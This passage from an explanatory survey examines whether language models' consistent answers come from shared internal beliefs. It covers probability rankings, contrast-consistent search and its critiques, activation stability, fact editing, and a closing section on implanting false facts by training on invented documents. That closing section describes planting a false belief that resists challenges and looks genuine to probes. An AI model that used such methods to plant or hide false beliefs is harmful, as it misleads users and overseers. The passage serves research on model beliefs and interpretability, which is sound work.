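The protocol for the Danube question uses only text, so it can't show what inside the model produces a wrong "no". Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities or activations can look for the cause more directly. Some have used consistency to search for where in the model a belief might be.

### Rival answers beneath a consistent one

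The easiest internal evidence to get is the probability a model assigns to answers it didn't give. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used number sequences with more than one correct continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15 goes up by 4, so the next number could be 19. But another rule also produces this sequence. It multiplies x by 3, for x = 2, 3 and 4, then combines each result with 3 by a bitwise OR, which writes a 1 wherever either number has a 1 in binary.

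| x | 3x | 3x in binary | After OR with 0011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

By this rule the next number is 15. Bartsch and colleagues told the models which families of rules they could use, and asked for the next number in one context and for the rule, as a line of Python code, in another. A pair of answers counted as consistent if the rule generated both the sequence and the model's own next number. With greedy decoding, text-davinci-003 was consistent 67% of the time, GPT-3.5 75% and GPT-4 82%. Models of the same accuracy that picked at random among the valid answers would have been consistent 9% to 15% of the time.

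That baseline is rather easy to beat. Adding 4 is far more familiar than a bitwise OR, so a model that preferred familiar rules would give consistent answers across contexts without carrying anything over between them.

The next test looks beneath the chosen answer. Let $S$ be the sequence and $C$ the set of its correct continuations. A model passes if a correct continuation $c'$ that it did not choose is still likelier than every wrong one:

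$$P(c' \mid S) > P(z \mid S) \quad \text{for all } z \notin C.$$

To pass when it answers 19, for example, the model must rate 15 as more likely than 16, 18 or any other wrong number. Bartsch and colleagues could run this test only on text-davinci-003, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide probabilities for the other two models. Even for text-davinci-003, it showed only the five most likely tokens. The model nearly always passed the test on continuations, but it passed at most 30% of the time on rules, which the researchers turned into multiple-choice questions.

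They conclude that even highly consistent models compute several answers, so consistent answers shouldn't be taken as a sign of internal consistency. The ranking does suggest that text-davinci-003 had computed more than one continuation, but it was the least consistent of the three models. The rival continuations also had a median log-probability of only about −13.8, or one in a million, compared with one in a billion for wrong answers. A model that would answer 15 once in a million runs is consistent for practical purposes.

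Rival answers are not evidence against a shared source. For example, someone who is 80% sure of a date and gives that date to everyone who asks is drawing on a single belief, which leaves some room for other dates.

### Searching activations for something consistent

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used consistency to search for a model's beliefs in its activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs neither the model's answers nor a list of correct ones. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and on the assumption that few other things a model represents are consistent in this way.

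The method starts by writing each yes/no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is just which word came last. To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a probe $p$ that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the text is true. For each question, training minimises

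$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to one. The second penalises hedging, since otherwise a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. These are the losses for four probes on the question "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?":

| Probe | "Yes" | "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
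| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fairly sure of the right answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Certain of the right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of the wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2022 or earlier on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those sets, the unsupervised probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal more information than the unsupervised probes recovered.

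"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tried to prompt models into wrong answers by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still contained information that separated right from wrong when the model's answers had got worse, and comparing answers alone could not have shown this.

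### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

In the table, a probe that is certain of the wrong answer has the same perfect loss as one that is certain of the right answer. Burns and colleagues allow for probes that are wrong on every question by scoring each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then keeping the better result, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy. But a probe can also have a perfect loss while being right on some questions and wrong on others, in any pattern.

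Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a critique from Google DeepMind, prove this in a couple of lines. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe give $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss is

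$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0.$$

The first term cancels, and the second is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. So this probe achieves a perfect loss by labeling "Yes" true for every question with an even number of letters and "No" true for all the others. Any property of questions can be used to build such a probe, because the loss only requires a property that flips when "Yes" becomes "No".

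The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a model's activations contain the letter count in a form that a simple probe can read. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and a set of positive and negative film reviews.

First they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. In a more realistic version, they added a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review's sentiment.

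How much the Alice result proves is debatable. The prompt said that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, so her opinion was the correct prediction for what came next. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may have tracked only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than her opinion. A third experiment avoids both problems. In it, Alice dislikes capitalism and misclassifies any text about a company, but she never states a view on the text in question. Nearly half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still gave her wrong answer on texts about companies while doing well on all other texts.

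The result most damaging to the case for consistency comes from Farquhar and colleagues' comparison of the probes with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most. This technique makes no use of consistency, yet its predictions closely matched those of the probes. The good results of 2022 therefore probably came more from comparing "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question than from requiring their probabilities to add up to one.

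Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four standards for belief, tried the method on simpler material in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b for plain factual sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Last-layer probes gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and sentences with one 0.04. They had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. The journal version (2025) restricts that diagnosis to the more flexible, nonlinear probes. Linear probes couldn't separate the two kinds of sentence after the subtraction, but training them still produced other low-loss directions unrelated to truth.

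A better way of removing distractions wouldn't be enough, Levinstein and Herrmann argue, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. For any sentence $x$ and any further property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the same requirement as a probe for "true". Requiring probes to satisfy more rules of probability would exclude some such properties but leave many others. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that representing what various political groups or famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and that a probe for one person's reasonably coherent beliefs would pass any test of coherence.

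Later work has mostly tried to fix the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the step that subtracts the averages, first sorting the activations into groups and then normalising each group separately. If the "Banana" prompts form one group and the "Shed" prompts another, the random word no longer separates "Yes" from "No" within either group. This should deal with crude distractions, but it can't distinguish the model's own view from one it attributes to Alice.

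In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied the search to pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only in the word "not". As a control, they then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models whose activations had separated the pairs well, so the probes in those models were responding to what "not" does to a sentence and not only to an extra word. But the statements were mostly stereotypes and their denials, so a probe for social acceptability would pass this control as easily as a probe for truth. Neither repair solves the problem raised by the theorem.

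### One fact across wordings and languages

Contrast-consistent search looks for a single direction that separates true from false on every subject. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's activations for one fact stay in roughly the same place when the question changes. This is a narrower question, and it is closer to the idea of a shared source.

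In one item, Shi and colleagues ask the model for the native language of the writer Aagje Deken, which was Dutch. They give it the original question and four kinds of variation: paraphrases, different formats, added context and other languages. They record the activations in the last quarter of the model's layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and average them for each kind of variation.

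Switching to another language moves the activations for every item, often in much the same way. To correct for this, they use the other items to estimate the common movement, as a mixture of rotation, scaling and shift, and then undo it. This removes 93% to 96% of the squared movement. They divide what is left by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, such as two people's native languages. If $d$ is the result, taking the median over the kinds of variation and the mean over layers, the item's latent state stability is

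$$\text{LSS} = \frac{1}{1 + d}.$$

An item scores 1 if the variation doesn't move it, and 0.5 if the variation moves it as far as the typical distance to a different item.

The second measure, knowledge topology stability, is how well items keep their arrangement relative to one another when conditions change. If the activations for two Dutch writers are closer to each other than to those for a Turkish writer when the question is in English, the same should hold in other languages. Shi and colleagues rank all the distances between items of one kind under two conditions and compute the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same.

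They applied both measures to 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems, 4,411 items in all, with 76,766 queries. The 16 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy, facts | LSS, facts | Accuracy, mathematics | LSS, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 0.407 | 69.9% | 0.624 |
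| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.5% | 0.445 | 74.4% | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.6% | 0.394 | 75.6% | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.3% | 0.486 | 2.2% | 0.684 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.5% | 0.638 | 77.2% | 0.693 |

Stability doesn't rise steadily with model size. In both the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest model is less stable than the second largest, although it is more accurate. Gemma 3 1B solves almost none of the mathematics problems, yet its activations for them are more stable than those of Qwen2.5-32B, which solves three quarters. A model can evidently represent a problem in much the same way each time without being able to solve it.

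The scores for facts are also lower than they may look, since an average of 0.407 implies that $d$ averages at least 1.46. So in Qwen2.5-7B, even after the correction, varying the question moves the activations for a fact further, on average, than the typical distance to a different fact. One wouldn't expect this if the model simply fetched the same stored state every time. But activations have thousands of dimensions, and much of the movement may be in directions that don't affect the answer.

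For their main result, Shi and colleagues used items that a model answers correctly in the original wording. They held out one kind of variation at a time, measured stability on the rest and checked the model's accuracy on the held-out kind. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% on items with high state stability and 66.3% on items with low stability. Dividing the items by the topology measure gave 90.1% and 65.8%. Measurements of the activations therefore help predict which correct answers will hold when the question is changed.

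Familiarity could produce this correlation, as with the neighbour scores of Xu and colleagues. A model would probably have both more stable activations and more reliable answers for facts it has read about often. The topology measure applies to a whole kind of fact, so its wider gap may be partly because some kinds of fact are easier than others.

The internal measures also require access to a model's activations, yet they add little to the outputs for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust. Shi and colleagues built a predictor of failures from features of a model's outputs. Adding both stability measures raised its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, from 0.715 to 0.733 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.599 to 0.615 for the 3-billion-parameter version.

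It matters, too, that the measurements come from the last quarter of the layers. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues took a reworded question and replaced its activation in one layer with the activation from the original question. As a control, they used the activation from a different item of the same kind. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer:

| Depth of the layer | Activation from the same item | Activation from a different item |
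|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50–75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

Because this is an intervention, it shows that the late activations help determine the answer. But it also suggests that the answer is largely settled by this point. Two late activations may then be similar mainly because the model is about to output "Dutch" both times, which we would already know from the matching answers. A shared source would have to be earlier in the computation, where the model gets "Dutch" from. In the middle layers, at the one position Shi and colleagues altered, it made hardly any difference which item the activation came from.

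### Agreement between layers

Other researchers use "internal consistency" to mean agreement among a model's layers during a single run. In 2024, Zhihui Xie and colleagues measured this by decoding a provisional answer from each intermediate layer and comparing it with the final answer. Lines of reasoning that led to correct answers tended to show more agreement, so the researchers gave lines with more agreement greater weight in a vote.

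This agreement between layers indicates how early and how firmly a model settles on an answer in one run, but not whether another run would draw on the same source. For example, every late layer could favour "Dutch" when the question is in English and "German" when it is in Japanese, and each run would still look internally consistent. Layers can also disagree when the runs do share a source, if the model retrieves the fact late.

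### What a causal test requires

None of these measurements can show that one state produces several answers, because that requires changing the state and seeing which answers change with it. Cox and colleagues changed answers by altering activations, but the direction they used represented "yes" or "no" in general rather than a particular fact.

Suppose researchers find an activation that seems to encode the Danube's length and change it to represent 1,000 km. If the model's answers share this source, the model should give a length of about 1,000 km in both English and German, rank the Rhine as longer, and plan a shorter boat trip. It should still place Vienna on the Danube. An equally large change in a random direction shouldn't have these effects. Because damage to the model could also change the related answers, they must all change in the way the new length implies.

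Researchers who edit facts in models already use checks of this sort. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes the ones in the RippleEdits benchmark. After an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should give that person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of Paisley Park Records' founder (Prince), or when the question uses another name for him. Facts about Prince unrelated to his siblings should stay the same.

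The question about the record label is especially useful because it doesn't contain the name "Prince". The ordinary paraphrases all share that surface cue, so an edit could change the answers to them just by attaching a new response to the name.

Even for ordinary paraphrases, an edit often fails to carry over. ROME is an editing method that rewrites weights in a single layer. When Shi and colleagues used it on Llama 2 7B, an older model, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.9% of the edited questions in the wording used for the edit, but for only 67.4% in other wordings. Perhaps the model draws on partly different internal sources for different wordings. Or perhaps there is one source, and ROME overrides the route from one wording to the answer without changing that source. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that a researcher can almost always control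 the answer to one wording without reliably controlling the answers to its paraphrases.

Shi and colleagues then raised ROME's result on other wordings to 75.8% with a method that takes stability into account. This gain doesn't show that stability causes reliable answers, because the method also adds a correction to the model's activations, fitted separately for each fact on 100 prompts, and that correction could account for the gain by itself.

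### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test of how far a changed fact spreads. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that had absorbed the false fact should give a higher estimate. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear replies.

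They compared three ways of introducing the fact. The first was a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights, here one for each sentence of a longer description. The third was training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

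| Method | Related tasks and estimates | When challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Mostly followed the false fact | Model often gave it up |
| Targeted weight changes | Mostly didn't follow | Model gave it up |
| Training on documents | Mostly followed, except for some very implausible facts | Model usually kept it |

The challenges included telling the model that its training had contained something false and having another model argue against the fact over four turns. Llama often argued back when it had learned the fact from documents. In probes of its activations, these implanted facts also looked much like genuine ones, unless they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

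A common cause can make many answers agree even when the model is, in effect, only acting as if a claim were true. The instruction in the prompt was a single passage of text, and it changed the code, the safety rules and the estimate together. Yet the model readily dropped the claim under pressure, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for a genuine fact.

The targeted changes failed in a more informative way, often implanting one aspect or consequence of the fact without the rest. If Llama had used a single record of baking temperatures for everything, and AlphaEdit had changed it, the other answers should have changed too. So either there was no such record or the edit missed it. AlphaEdit also had to break each description into many single statements, which it wasn't designed to do, so the method may partly explain the failure.

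Training on documents comes closest to giving a model a belief with consequences. The tasks looked nothing like the documents, and some effects were surprisingly indirect. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But this doesn't test for a shared source in the way described above, because training can change weights throughout the model. The invented documents also came from descriptions that spelled out some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned some of these implications separately. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was important, and that training on paraphrases of the description generalized less well. Variety could help a model connect the fact to its other knowledge, or it could just supply more separate associations.

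The false law of gravity also shows how incomplete the result can be. Under this law, gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. After training, the model used the cube when it solved physics problems. It could still identify the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. The training had changed the answers to one family of questions, but whatever the model used to check the text still contained the correct law.
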